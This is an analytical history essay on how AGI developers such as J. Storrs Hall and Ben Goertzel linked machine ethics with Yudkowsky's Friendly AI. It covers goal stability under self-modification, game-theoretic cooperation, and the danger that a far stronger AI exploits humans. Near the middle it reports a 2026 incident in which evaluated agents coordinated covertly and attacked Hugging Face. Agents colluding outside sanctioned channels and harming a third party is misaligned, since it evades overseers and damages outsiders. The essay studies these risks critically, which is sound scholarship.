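# How Builders of General AI Linked Machine Ethics and Friendly AI, 2000 to 2026

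## Machine ethics, Friendly AI and the people building general AI

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that make moral decisions or follow moral principles. Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a powerful AI whose goals are, and stay, good for humans. Both took shape in the 2000s, but they involved different people and different kinds of machines. Philosophers and computer scientists at universities worked on machine ethics, mostly with household robots and hospital software in mind. Friendly AI came from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It focused on an AI that improves itself far beyond human ability.

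A third group was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to learn and reason across the range of tasks humans can do. Four of its members, J. Storrs Hall, Ben Goertzel, Bill Hibbard and Pei Wang, also wrote about how such machines should behave. They knew people in one or both of the other groups and shared mailing lists with them, but it is harder to establish how much they carried ideas between the two.

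### Moral decisions for near-term machines

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson did much to start machine ethics as an academic field. In the introduction to their 2011 anthology, *Machine Ethics*, they distinguish it from the ethics of using machines, where responsibility always rests with the human user. They argue that a machine that works unsupervised needs moral principles of its own, or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas it meets. In one of their examples, a robot in a demonstration video asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, asks to see the empty pillbox and lectures her on the importance of taking it, while a relative watches online. Even this simple device for setting and giving reminders violates the woman's autonomy and privacy.

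The field relied on the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built limits into it, such as a cash machine programmed not to cheat customers. An explicit ethical agent represents the moral considerations and calculates the best action from them. Susan Anderson made the explicit agent the field's ultimate goal, arguing that people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify its actions by citing a principle. Some contributors to the anthology disagreed and did not want machines to make ethical decisions at all.

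The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen built a small program of the explicit kind. *MedEthEx* (2006) presents it as an adviser for health care workers. It deals with cases in which a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice, which are respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a given case. For each training case, the researchers entered numbers for how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, along with the answer they believed bioethicists agreed on. A learning method called inductive logic programming then searched for a rule that fitted the answers. This type of dilemma allows 18 combinations of the duties, and the researchers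 reported that four training cases were enough to produce a principle covering the rest.

That is a real result on a very small problem. The program chose between two actions, and people had already done the hard part by judging how badly each action would violate each duty.

The small scale was partly tactical. In *Towards Moral Machines*, a conversation published by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), Michael Anderson recalled that around 2000 most people thought of ethical machines as science fiction. He and Susan Anderson therefore chose to focus on immediate, practical concerns, hoping to convince doubters that the need was real. He left open whether superintelligence would also become real, but said that if it did, people who had not thought much about how such machines should treat them would probably have little say in it.

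### A goal that survives self-modification

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, started with the kind of machine that the Andersons left for later. He wanted any AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world to help humans and not harm them, however much more advanced it became. He planned for a hard takeoff, in which AI improves itself from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman very quickly; his glossary gives the time as days or hours. He did so partly because he thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, and partly out of an engineer's caution. A bridge designer assumes far more and far heavier traffic than anyone forecasts. Similarly, an AI that stays Friendly with enormous power is likely to stay Friendly running traffic lights, but the reverse may not hold.

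The problem is unusual because of self-modification, an AI's rewriting of its own program, possibly including its goals. A list of prohibitions would not protect against such a system, because it could edit the list. Yudkowsky proposed building safety into the goals themselves. In his design, Friendliness is the only supergoal, the top goal that all the AI's other goals serve. Every other goal, including self-improvement, is a subgoal, valued only for its likely contribution to the supergoal.

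He gave a numerical example of how the design calculates value. If taking action A scores 23.75 and not taking it scores 8.94, A's value is the difference, 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A inherits 83% of that value, about 12.29. If A loses its value, or the event turns out not to lead to A, the event loses its inherited value. The design uses the same rule to handle a well-known scenario in which an AI ordered to solve a famous mathematical problem turns the solar system into computers and kills everyone in the process. Under a supergoal of Friendliness, a solution has value only to the extent that it benefits people, so a plan that kills them inherits no value.

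Decision theorists have a more general tool for such rankings. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, so that an agent can rank outcomes. When the agent is unsure what an action *a* will bring about, it multiplies the utility U(*s*) of each possible state *s* by the probability of that state given the action, and adds up the products:

expected utility of *a* = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

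The agent then takes the action with the highest total. A supergoal and a utility function play similar roles, since everything else gets its value from them. Neither one by itself establishes which states of the world should have high values.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI with full access to its own code would leave its supergoal alone. It would judge a change to its goals as it judges any other action, by the goals it has at that moment. Stripping out its Friendliness would lead it to do unfriendly things, a bad result by its present goals, so it would not make the change. He compares the AI to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but had no reason to, because people would have been hurt. The same reasoning counts against rules imposed from outside, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," Yudkowsky wrote. A self-modifying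 AI keeps a feature only if its own goals support it, and will sooner or later discard one that they do not.

The argument protects a botched supergoal just as well as a good one. Yudkowsky saw this problem and devoted much of the document to it. He proposed that the AI treat what its programmers say about Friendliness as evidence about a target they have described imperfectly, not as the definition of the target. The AI would then treat a later correction as better information and have no reason to resist it. It was unclear whether anyone could build such an AI. The argument assumes that the AI's actions all derive from one explicit goal and that it correctly predicts what its edits to itself will do. In 2001 Yudkowsky had a design on paper but no working system of that kind on which to test it.

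Yudkowsky's division of the problem shows how far his approach was from the Andersons'. He separated content (getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly), acquisition (getting it to learn what is right) and structure (getting it to want to learn), and held that only structure is unique to Friendly AI. By that division, MedEthEx is all content and acquisition. It has no mechanism for preserving its principle and needs none, because it cannot rewrite itself. *Creating Friendly AI* offers little guidance for a nurse with a reluctant patient beyond a general deference to what each person wants.

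The fields had some common ground. Yudkowsky argued at length that selfishness is a product of evolution and that a machine need not have it. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, a contributor to the Andersons' anthology, took much the same view of human wrongdoing and hoped for machines free of it. Wallach's editorial for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, *The Conscience Of The Machine*, listed "Friendly AI" as one of five names for a single new field, alongside "Machine Ethics" and "Roboethics". Wallach adopted the term but gave less attention to the problem Yudkowsky used it for. He described the field's work for the foreseeable future as making autonomous systems safe and keeping their actions in line with human values, and he treated talk of human-like machines as highly speculative.

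### The builders

The AGI community of those years was small and argumentative. Goertzel ran two companies that aimed to build general AI, first Webmind in New York and then Novamente, and code from Novamente became the basis of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Members did much of their arguing on two email lists, Goertzel's AGI list and Yudkowsky's SL4, short for "shock level four", a grade on his scale of how startling an idea about the future is. The community also met annually at the AGI conferences, which Goertzel dates from 2006.

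J. Storrs Hall is a computer scientist who has also worked on nanotechnology. His essay "Ethics for Machines" was on the web by 2001, and he published a book on the same theme, *Beyond AI*, in 2007.

Ben Goertzel, who trained as a mathematician, did more than anyone to popularize the term AGI. He has spent his career designing general AI systems and has repeatedly proposed ways to give them good values.

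Bill Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) that machines much smarter than people should value the long-term well-being of all humans. He also called for a public movement to regulate the design of such machines.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, worked with Goertzel at Webmind. He designed NARS, a reasoning system for situations where knowledge and computing time are always insufficient.

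### Goertzel and the Singularity Institute

Of the four, Goertzel had the closest formal ties to Yudkowsky's organization, the Singularity Institute. They began in 2000, when, as Goertzel recalled in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Yudkowsky visited Webmind to persuade the company to stop its work, or failing that to think very hard about safety. On the same visit Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself. Goertzel regards this as a contradiction that Yudkowsky never resolved, but it looks more like the institute's declared policy. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that the institute had started its own Friendly AI project because Friendly AI should arrive before other dangerous technologies, and that it was also trying to win over other AI projects.

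An email from the time is consistent with this story, though it does not mention the visit. In *Re: "friendly AI" research*, sent to a mailing list on 24 October 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he and Goertzel had been trading comments on SL4 and were putting off a fuller discussion until each had read the other's technical documents. Their main difference was that Goertzel was thinking of an AI that grows more intelligent slowly and still operates within a human economy, while Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was likelier, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. Despite this disagreement, *Creating Friendly AI* appeared eight months later with an endorsement at the front from Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

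Goertzel described the Singularity Institute's later financial support for OpenCog in a 2010 essay on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies site, where he also attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". The Singularity Institute and Novamente together provided OpenCog's seed funding in 2008, and Goertzel was the Singularity Institute's Director of Research while that funding lasted. After Michael Vassar took over the leadership from Tyler Emerson, the relationship dwindled, and the organization decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus. Goertzel gave up the title after some delay and stayed on as an adviser.

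Goertzel's 2025 essay instead calls the post "Head of Research" and places it in the "early aughts", several years before OpenCog existed. The 2010 version is almost certainly right, because he wrote it within about two years of the events and tied the title to a grant with a known date. In June 2001, the endorsement in *Creating Friendly AI* also identified him only as an author and Webmind's chief technology officer. The 2025 essay is loose about dates elsewhere too. It puts his edited book *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2005, but the published volume carries a 2007 copyright. So the post began around 2008 and ended before the 2010 essay.

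In a 2010 essay on the IEET site, Goertzel wrote that OpenCog was the only research he ever directed at the Singularity Institute. Other people ran the rest, and occasional talk of working in a more unified way came to nothing. His title alone could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the head of an AGI project had steered research on Friendly AI, or that Friendly AI had shaped OpenCog. The grant shows that the two sides trusted each other enough to share costs, but it is poor evidence that they exchanged ideas.

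### What "intermediary" can mean

Calling Goertzel or Hall an intermediary between machine ethics and Friendly AI could mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The least demanding test is whether a person was active in both fields, which tables of contents and job titles are enough to establish. Hall meets it. Yudkowsky listed Hall's essay "Ethics for Machines" in 2001 among a handful of readings specifically about Friendly AI. Ten years later, Anderson and Anderson included the essay in the opening part of their anthology and another piece by Hall in the closing part.

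An intermediary can also be an idea that someone takes from one field and uses in the other. Hibbard wrote his 2005 paper for a symposium on machine ethics, and in it he used the idea of the singularity, a point at which AI-driven technological change becomes too fast for humans to follow. That idea was far more common on SL4 than among people who worked on medical dilemmas. Two people can easily reach the same idea independently, so to show that one was borrowed, one has to read the argument closely and trace where its parts came from.

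The strongest claim is that the other field then adopted the idea. This requires that someone in that field used it in a design or argument that would have come out differently without it. Yudkowsky's reading list is not enough evidence, because it shows only that he knew Hall's essay and thought it worth reading, along with a criticism of it by Peter Voss, another AI developer, which he listed directly underneath. A chapter in an anthology is not enough either, unless other machine ethicists went on to use it.

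## J. Storrs Hall's plan to give machines a conscience

Few people addressed both fields as readily as Hall. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a talk on machine ethics to the American Philosophical Association in December 2006 and, nine months later, one on Asimov's laws at the Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute organized. Between 2000 and 2011 he kept returning to the question of how to get a machine much smarter than people to behave well when nobody could force it to. He wanted to give it a conscience, meaning an inborn capacity for morality together with an ethical code that it learns. He took longer to explain why a machine that could rewrite itself would keep its conscience, and that part of his argument is weaker.

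### Moral codes as products of evolution

In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) began by comparing human morality to language. Children learn the grammar of their native language without studying it, because human brains have structures suited to learning certain kinds of language. Hall proposed that people also have an "ethical instinct", a readiness to learn and obey moral codes within certain limits. The codes vary between cultures, as languages do, but share many features.

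A moral rule differs from a custom because it gets people to do things they would not otherwise do. Whether a society calls a color "red" or "rouge" matters little, as long as everyone agrees. But social animals often face situations in which the best choice for each individual harms the group. Before modern science, people also could not foresee many long-term effects of their actions. A rule that went against self-interest or common sense could therefore help a group that followed it, even if nobody in the group knew why. The rules could start almost at random. Groups with useful rules would spread them by growing, conquering their neighbors or attracting imitators.

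Hall concluded that "the codes are smarter than the people are". He distrusted proposals to replace inherited rules with a general principle, such as doing whatever most benefits the people as a whole. He argued that human brains are equipped to follow rules, not to make that calculation, and that people who revise their own moral code usually begin by bringing it closer to their self-interest. But he allowed that computer simulations might eventually help people improve on tradition.

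This warning is a problem for anyone who expects machines to improve themselves, because a machine that can edit its own moral code could change far more of it than people can change of theirs. Hall addressed the problem in one sentence in 2000. He thought machines as smart as people would see that creatures who are intelligent but not all-knowing need morality, and would thank their makers for a conscience instead of looking for ways around it.

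### Why humans get no special protection

Hall opposed backing up the conscience with special instructions protecting humans, because he thought a machine smarter than its programmers would find loopholes in the instructions, reinterpret them or program them away. Yudkowsky made much the same objection to Asimov's laws a year later, but his answer was to make Friendliness toward humans the AI's supergoal. Hall wanted a universal ethics that would be as valuable to the robots as to people, so that the robots would have their own reason to keep it. He also expected them to build still smarter robots, which would need the same ethics.

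To see what such an ethics might require, Hall adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. Rawls had them choose the society whose worst position is best. Hall thought this was a mistake, since nobody is trying to assign them the worst position, and had them compare the average over all positions instead. He then included machines among the positions they might occupy. A world where every human has a staff of robot servants looks less appealing to someone who will probably be one of the robots. Adding "robotic demigods", wiser and better than humans in every way, makes an all-human world more appealing, because the chooser might be a demigod and would otherwise still benefit from their help.

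Hall concluded by the end of the essay that if people can build machines that surpass them morally as well as intellectually, "we are bound to do so". He argued that whatever people value, from knowledge to the Earth's biosphere, would be safer with beings who valued it more than people do. He thought machines left to themselves would eventually evolve consciences, but only after many societies of AIs had ruined themselves by fighting, and he did not want to wait.

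Hall's demigods make the world better because he stipulates that they would act for everyone's benefit, and getting real machines to do that is the problem he set out to solve. His account of what would make a machine morally superior is also strange. Under his theory, a moral code is better the more it makes a society prosper, and his signs of prosperity include a large population and military power. A civilization of machines that crowded humans out could have both.

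Peter Voss, the AI developer whose criticism Yudkowsky listed beneath Hall's essay, objected to this part of it in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*. He complained that Hall had neither clearly defined nor justified his implied goal of "group dynamism", and that Hall had confused description with prescription. Voss is right about the second point. Evolution may explain why people have the moral codes they have, but it does not follow that a machine ought to adopt whichever code spreads best. Hall admitted that his theory deals much less with what is good for individuals than many others do, which is a serious gap in an ethics meant to keep individual humans safe.

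### Traits that survive self-improvement

In a December 2006 lecture, also titled *Ethics for Machines*, Hall stated the problem he had passed over more sharply. He divided an AI's mind into two parts. The world model contains what the machine knows and predicts the results of each action it might take. The utility function ranks those results. Chess programs work roughly like this. Hall acknowledged that real minds do not, because the world is too complicated, but he thought people could still learn something about any future AI from the simple model.

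The machine can improve its world model by doing science, checking its predictions against what happens. It has no such check on its utility function, because its only standard of good and bad is the utility function it already has. Yudkowsky had relied on this to keep an AI Friendly, but Hall saw it as a problem because he wanted machines to grow morally, as children outgrow a morality of "mine, mine, mine". He also doubted that the original goals would keep their meaning. A mind that came to understand the world in completely new terms might find that its old concepts of good and bad no longer applied. For instance, an AI built to protect people might have to decide whether a simulated mind is a person.

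Hall's solution was to look for invariants, the mathematical term for properties that stay the same while the thing that has them changes. He wanted to identify traits that would survive any amount of redesign and give the first machines good versions of them. Goertzel had been asking since 2002 which values would survive self-modification. Hall's candidates were closer to character traits than to values, and he said finding more of them was more important than the particular ones on his list.

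Hall began with the love of knowledge. Whatever goals a machine has, it will pursue them better with a more accurate model of the world, so it has no reason to remove its own curiosity.

Self-interest was a less obvious choice. Engineers mostly copy the features that work from one generation of machines to the next. Once AIs help choose those features, Hall argued, an AI motivated to get its own ideas into the next generation will have an evolutionary advantage over one that is not. He therefore expected self-interested machines whether or not anyone wanted them. But he also thought self-interest could be useful, because a creature that does not care what happens to it has little reason not to go berserk. He called self-interest "enlightened" when it leads a creature to hold back because it expects others to retaliate.

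In Hall's plan, the self-interested machine should also understand game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Hall had noticed that in computer tournaments between simple programs, the winning strategy was often slightly nicer than the average of the population it competed in. Once that strategy had spread, a still nicer one could do better, but the nicest strategies would have been "eaten alive" if they had arrived at the beginning. He called this pattern the moral ladder. An AI that understood it would not need to learn it by cheating and suffering for it. It would know that its best chance was to be a little nicer than everyone around it, and would look for others that knew the same.

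Such machines would need to recognize one another, so his next invariant was trustworthiness that others can check. Hall suggested that an AI publish the source code of its utility function, so that other AIs could see its goals without seeing all its knowledge. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of *Beyond AI* (2007), he compared this with human anger. Taking revenge can harm the victim further, but a known thirst for revenge deters wrongdoers because it commits the victim in advance to hitting back. A machine that could show its code would have a better way to make commitments and would not need anger.

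The lecture ended with a fifth trait, a long planning horizon. Early chess programs looked only a few moves ahead, and would take a pawn with the queen even if they would lose the queen on the next move. Hall argued that a machine that plans further ahead is more likely to take into account that others will discover its cheating, especially if those others are also very intelligent.

A machine hostile to humans would also have good reasons to keep most of the traits on this list, such as accurate knowledge, long-range planning and self-protection. These traits survive self-improvement because they are useful for any goal, so finding them in a machine is weak evidence of which goals it has. Publishing the machine's utility function is more promising, since it would at least let others learn those goals. But publication would not improve a bad utility function, and two ruthless machines could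 use it to make a pact against everyone else.

In *Ethics for Self-Improving Machines* (2011), his chapter for the Andersons' anthology, Hall argued for building real AIs as close to the two-part model as possible, though he conceded that in practice the parts would be "intertwined, heuristic, and partial". His reason was a theorem from economics that applies to any agent whose preferences do not amount to a single numerical ranking of the possible states of the world. Others can lead such an agent through voluntary trades that leave it worse and worse off by its own reckoning. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it starts with B, it will pay a cent to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. It then has B again and is three cents poorer.

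The theorem gives a reason to make an AI's preferences consistent, but not to choose one consistent ranking over another. An AI that always ranked a world without humans first would lose no money this way. Developers also did not build AI on Hall's model. Today's leading systems are large neural networks with no separate world model and utility function, so the same billions of learned numbers hold both what they know and whatever preferences they have. Some companies publish those numbers, but other machines cannot simply read a system's goals from them. Hall's most original safeguard therefore cannot work for these systems without a way to extract their goals.

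### When cooperation pays

The argument therefore depends mainly on the idea that a self-interested machine that understands game theory will choose to cooperate. Hall based this idea on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs repeatedly played a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

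The calculation changes when the game is repeated. Suppose that after every round there is a 90% chance of another, so that a pair plays ten rounds on average. Suppose also that each player either always defects or uses tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, so each expects 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 points. Against a constant defector, a tit-for-tat player gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each later one, for an expected total of 9.

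| Expected points for | against tit-for-tat | against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defector | 14 | 10 |

A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors scores 9 points to their 10, but a small group can get established if its members meet each other often enough. If a share *p* of their meetings is with their own kind, they average 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*), which is more than 10 once *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. If everyone meets at random, the defectors gain a little from exploiting the newcomers, and the threshold rises to 1/17, or about 6%. Once tit-for-tat has taken over, a lone defector cannot spread, because it scores 14 while the others score 30. This is the sort of process behind Hall's moral ladder. It also helps explain his interest in published utility functions, because machines that could recognize trustworthy partners would meet them more often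 than by chance.

The calculation also shows why he wanted machines to plan far ahead. If the chance of another round were 50%, a player facing tit-for-tat would expect 6 points whether it always cooperated or always defected. Below that, constant defection would score higher, and a machine that ignores the future behaves as if the chance were zero.

All of this assumes that the victim of a defection can retaliate. Hall discussed this problem under the heading "The Bad News". AIs might differ in ability far more than humans do, he wrote, and this "could negate the evolutionary pressure to reciprocal altruism". Suppose one player in the example is so strong that its partner can neither retaliate nor leave. The strong player expects 30 points if it cooperates and 50 if it exploits its partner in every round, leaving the partner with nothing. Planning further ahead now increases the incentive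 to exploit, because doing so earns 2 extra points in every future round. A machine with every trait on Hall's list except goodwill would work this out and defect.

The weaker side could prevent this without having equal power. Suppose its retaliation succeeds in a fraction *q* of the later rounds and cuts the exploiter's score from 5 to 1 each time. Exploitation then scores 50 − 36*q* points, and cooperation scores higher once *q* is above about 56%. So humans dealing with a stronger machine would have to be able to retaliate in somewhat more than half of the later rounds.

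Even AIs that cooperate well with each other may treat outsiders badly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They found partners and worked together, much as Hall expected AIs to do, but they harmed a third party. This was one incident in an artificial setting, and the agents were not playing Axelrod's game, but it is a reason not to treat cooperation among machines as a sign that they will be good to people.

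Hall hoped that intelligence itself would make machines more honest. He pointed out that career criminals tend to be less intelligent than other people, and that countries without the rule of law are poor. In the World Bank figures he used, wealth per person was about $439,000 in high-income countries and $7,500 in low-income ones, and most of the wealth in high-income countries consisted of people's skills and the value of their institutions. He concluded that lying and stealing benefit those who do them only in the very short term, and that smarter beings are more likely to know this.

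Peter McCluskey (2007), reviewing *Beyond AI* on his blog, replied that the low intelligence of most criminals is reassuring only if the number of criminals is what matters. He argued that one fairly smart criminal can do enormous harm, and gave Mao as an example. Another weakness is that Hall's evidence comes from societies of rough equals, where the police can reach almost everyone, so we can learn little from it about how intelligent beings behave when nobody can punish them.

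### Widgets and doohickeys

Hall also based his optimism on the economic law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbor Joe can make only one of either. You spend an eight-hour day making 64 widgets, Joe spends it making eight doohickeys, and you then trade him 12 widgets for all eight doohickeys.

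You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys. Making them all yourself would have taken eight and a half hours, so the trade has saved you half an hour. Joe has 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours to make. You both gain because you can make two widgets in the time it takes you to make a doohickey, while Joe can make only one. Any rate between one and two widgets per doohickey benefits you both. Hall concluded that AIs would gain by trading with people even if the AIs were far more productive.

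He was right that there would be gains, but they may not be enough for Joe to live on. You would never pay more than two widgets for a doohickey, so Joe cannot earn more than 16 widgets a day, which is too little if his food and rent cost 20. If you became a hundred times faster at making both products, a doohickey would still cost you two widgets and Joe could still earn at most 16, but you could outbid him for land and energy. If you became faster only at doohickeys, and could make eight an hour, each would cost you one widget and you would have no reason to trade with Joe.

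The example also assumes that Joe keeps his workshop. The half hour you save each day is worth four widgets to you. If you could make more than four a day with Joe's tools and electricity, you would gain more by taking them than by trading, unless somebody stopped you. Hall himself argued in the same chapter that, unless two agents have identical goals, each would rather use a resource for its own purposes than leave it to the other. He thought this applied even to two agents programmed to seek the good of humanity. So the case for trade, like the case for cooperation, depends on someone being able to enforce the rules against the stronger party.

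### The case against a hard takeoff

How much this matters depends on how far ahead of everyone else an AI could get. Hall thought an AI would not get far ahead, at least not quickly. In *Beyond AI* and in *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), a journal article based on another chapter of the book, he gave three reasons for doubting a hard takeoff.

First, the hardware was scarce. Hall estimated that only the ten or so most powerful supercomputers in the world could run an AI of human ability. Each cost millions of dollars, and their owners had other uses for them. Even if one of these machines ran AI full time, it would only approximate one normal human intelligence.

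His second reason was that getting computers to write programs was one of the least developed parts of the field, while a hard takeoff would require an early AI to write a better AI, which would write a better one still. Hall wrote that "any reasonable extrapolation of current practice" suggested that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". In the book, he added that even an AI able to do computer science would at first be just one more scientist among those already working hard to improve AI. Progress would speed up noticeably only when the AIs' combined effort began to rival that of the human researchers.

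Third, intelligence takes time to mature. Humans need years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field. Even with a complete theory of the mind, engineers would need years to turn it into software, and the early versions would be slow and full of bugs. Hall thought the first general AIs able to improve themselves would most likely take a full decade to become significantly more capable than humans. No single person or group would control what happened in that decade.

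Hall did not rule out a takeoff of some kind. Many AI researchers at the time regarded unlimited self-improvement as a fallacy, because every self-improving program so far had stopped improving. Hall disagreed, and his best argument was based on the scientific community. An individual scientist can get stuck on a mistaken view of a problem, but scientists as a group try many approaches and keep learning. If people could build one machine as intelligent as a human, they could build a community of such machines that worked the way science does. A self-sustaining takeoff would therefore require many AIs at the level of research scientists, and he expected this requirement to slow it down.

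But software is easy to copy, as Hall noted when explaining how AIs would reproduce, and he expected them to pass on learned concepts and experience as well. If one AI reaches the level of a research scientist, its developers can have a community of them as soon as they have enough computers to run the copies, without training each copy for a decade. Hall also calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast on hardware of the same price, fast enough to produce a human's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. That assumes computing power per dollar doubles every year. If it grew 1.5 times a year, the rate he had used in 2000, the software would still run almost 60 times as fast.

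McCluskey accepted that a very sudden takeoff was improbable but thought Hall was too reassured by this. He was most disappointed that Hall recognized the danger of unequal AIs but, in his view, dismissed it without much thought, calling the idea of a single AI taking over the world by its own efforts "ludicrous". McCluskey objected that the gap could open gradually, and that if some AIs kept improving faster than others for long enough, most of the book's discussion of ethics would become irrelevant. He compared this with the Neanderthals, who had little chance to adapt to the knowledge that modern humans were accumulating. He thought it was not obvious whether they would have done better if they had learned to trade with humans.

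The best objection to Hall's scheme is that AIs could become very unequal even on his slow timetable. Suppose two AIs start out equal, and one doubles its ability every six months while the other takes eight. Neither has a hard takeoff, but over Hall's decade the first doubles 20 times and the second 15, which leaves the first 32 times as capable. At some point the weaker AI may lose the power to punish the stronger, and humans, who would not be doubling at all, would lose it sooner.

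### Machines that program

Hall's forecast about secretaries and truck drivers has turned out to be wrong about programmers. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and does a growing share of their research. METR tracks the change with a measure called the time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

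In March 2025, the best time horizon on METR's largely software tasks was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, METR (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimization. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase each year.

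Hall had extrapolated from a field that was making little progress. In a footnote, he passed on his former colleague Lou Steinberg's explanation that a computer needs general knowledge of the world to understand from a short description what a program is supposed to do, and that the programs of the time lacked this knowledge. Steinberg's explanation has held up better than Hall's forecast. Language models learned about the world and about programming from the same large collections of text, so they overcame this obstacle early. Hall did not foresee that programming would be among the first skilled jobs general AI did well. In other respects he was too optimistic. He told his audience in 2006 that truly intelligent machines would probably appear within ten years.

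The failed forecast weakens his second reason most. He had assumed that machines would do more ordinary jobs for years before they could do AI research. Instead, the systems that answer office email also write software and run experiments on AI. METR now studies how much these systems speed up the work inside a company, and has published an independent assessment of the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026.

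Scarce hardware has not stopped anyone either, and Hall partly foresaw why. He wrote that once people believed AI had made a breakthrough, it would attract more money and talent, which might speed up progress before the machines did. This fairly describes the years after 2022, when companies began to spend far more on computers for AI than the multimillion-dollar supercomputers he had in mind would have cost.

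No AI has gone from human level to world domination in days, and several competing companies, in more than one country, are building the strongest systems. So far this looks more like Hall's picture than the one Yudkowsky planned for in 2001. But Hall's full decade looks doubtful. If the pace METR measured continued for two more years, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 2,700, more than a person works in a year. The trend may not last that long, and success on software tasks is not the same as good research. Still, Hall's moral argument needed a long period in which machines and people were close enough in power to hold each other to account, and the evidence since 2025 suggests that period will be shorter.

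Hall does not seem to have published anything on AI since 2023 that revisits the forecast. His best-known later book, *Where Is My Flying Car?*, is about technologies that failed to arrive. The undated notes to *Flying Cars, AI, Nanotech with a Scientist*, an El Podcast interview with Hall, quote him as saying that "the real danger isn't AI" but is that people will finally build the future and then ruin it.

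## Goertzel's 2002 value system and Yudkowsky's reply

In May 2002, more than four years before Hall lectured on invariants, Goertzel looked for something similar among an AI's values. He argued in *Thoughts on AI Morality* that abstract values are more likely than specific ones to survive as an AI rewrites itself (Goertzel, 2002). He therefore wanted to put abstract values at the top of the AI's value system and teach it kindness to humans as a lower-level value. He did not think Friendliness would stay at the top, where Yudkowsky's design put it.

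In an October 2000 email that Yudkowsky later passed on, Goertzel wrote that he had no "big" concerns about AI turning evil on its own, because it would not grow up among predators and prey. He worried more about evil people using it. By 2002 he considered a hard takeoff plausible and thought this made the morality of AGIs more urgent. Many of the essay's ideas came out of discussions with Yudkowsky and Voss, on SL4 and in person. Its reference list contains only works by Goertzel and his colleagues, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and by Yudkowsky. It includes nothing from machine ethics, which had barely begun as a field. Goertzel and Yudkowsky were also still working together. Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which presents his theory of the mind, for a book that Goertzel was co-editing.

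Goertzel warned several times that the essay was speculative. He called its contents "just speculations and intuitions" and said definite claims would be out of place until researchers had moderately intelligent AGIs to experiment with.

### Basic values and the dual network

Goertzel asked which moral systems are likely to survive among AGIs, and how to build AGIs that will act on a moral system people consider desirable. The first answer limits the second, since there is little point in giving a machine a value that it will soon discard. He mainly wanted AGIs to value human beings, and feared that they might come to feel about people as people feel about sheep, ants or copies of Microsoft Word.

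Goertzel divided values into basic values, which are very general, and derived values, the particular rules that a culture or individual builds on them. Nearly all humans value human life but derive very different rules from that value. Most Americans accepted capital punishment, while people in many other countries considered it barbaric. Goertzel concluded that if human cultures differ this much despite sharing the same biology, nobody should expect an AGI to arrive at modern Western morality by itself. He added that one species' basic value could be another's derived value. An AGI that valued life in general might treat human life as a special case, much as people treat the lives of cows.

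Goertzel thought basic and derived values were part of a larger structure he called the dual network, which he had proposed in the 1990s as a general feature of minds. The dual network combines a hierarchy with a web of sideways links. Concepts higher in the hierarchy are more abstract, and the parts of a mind that deal with them have a good deal of control over the parts that deal with the concepts under them. In a value system with this structure, the most abstract values are at the top and influence the more specific ones below.

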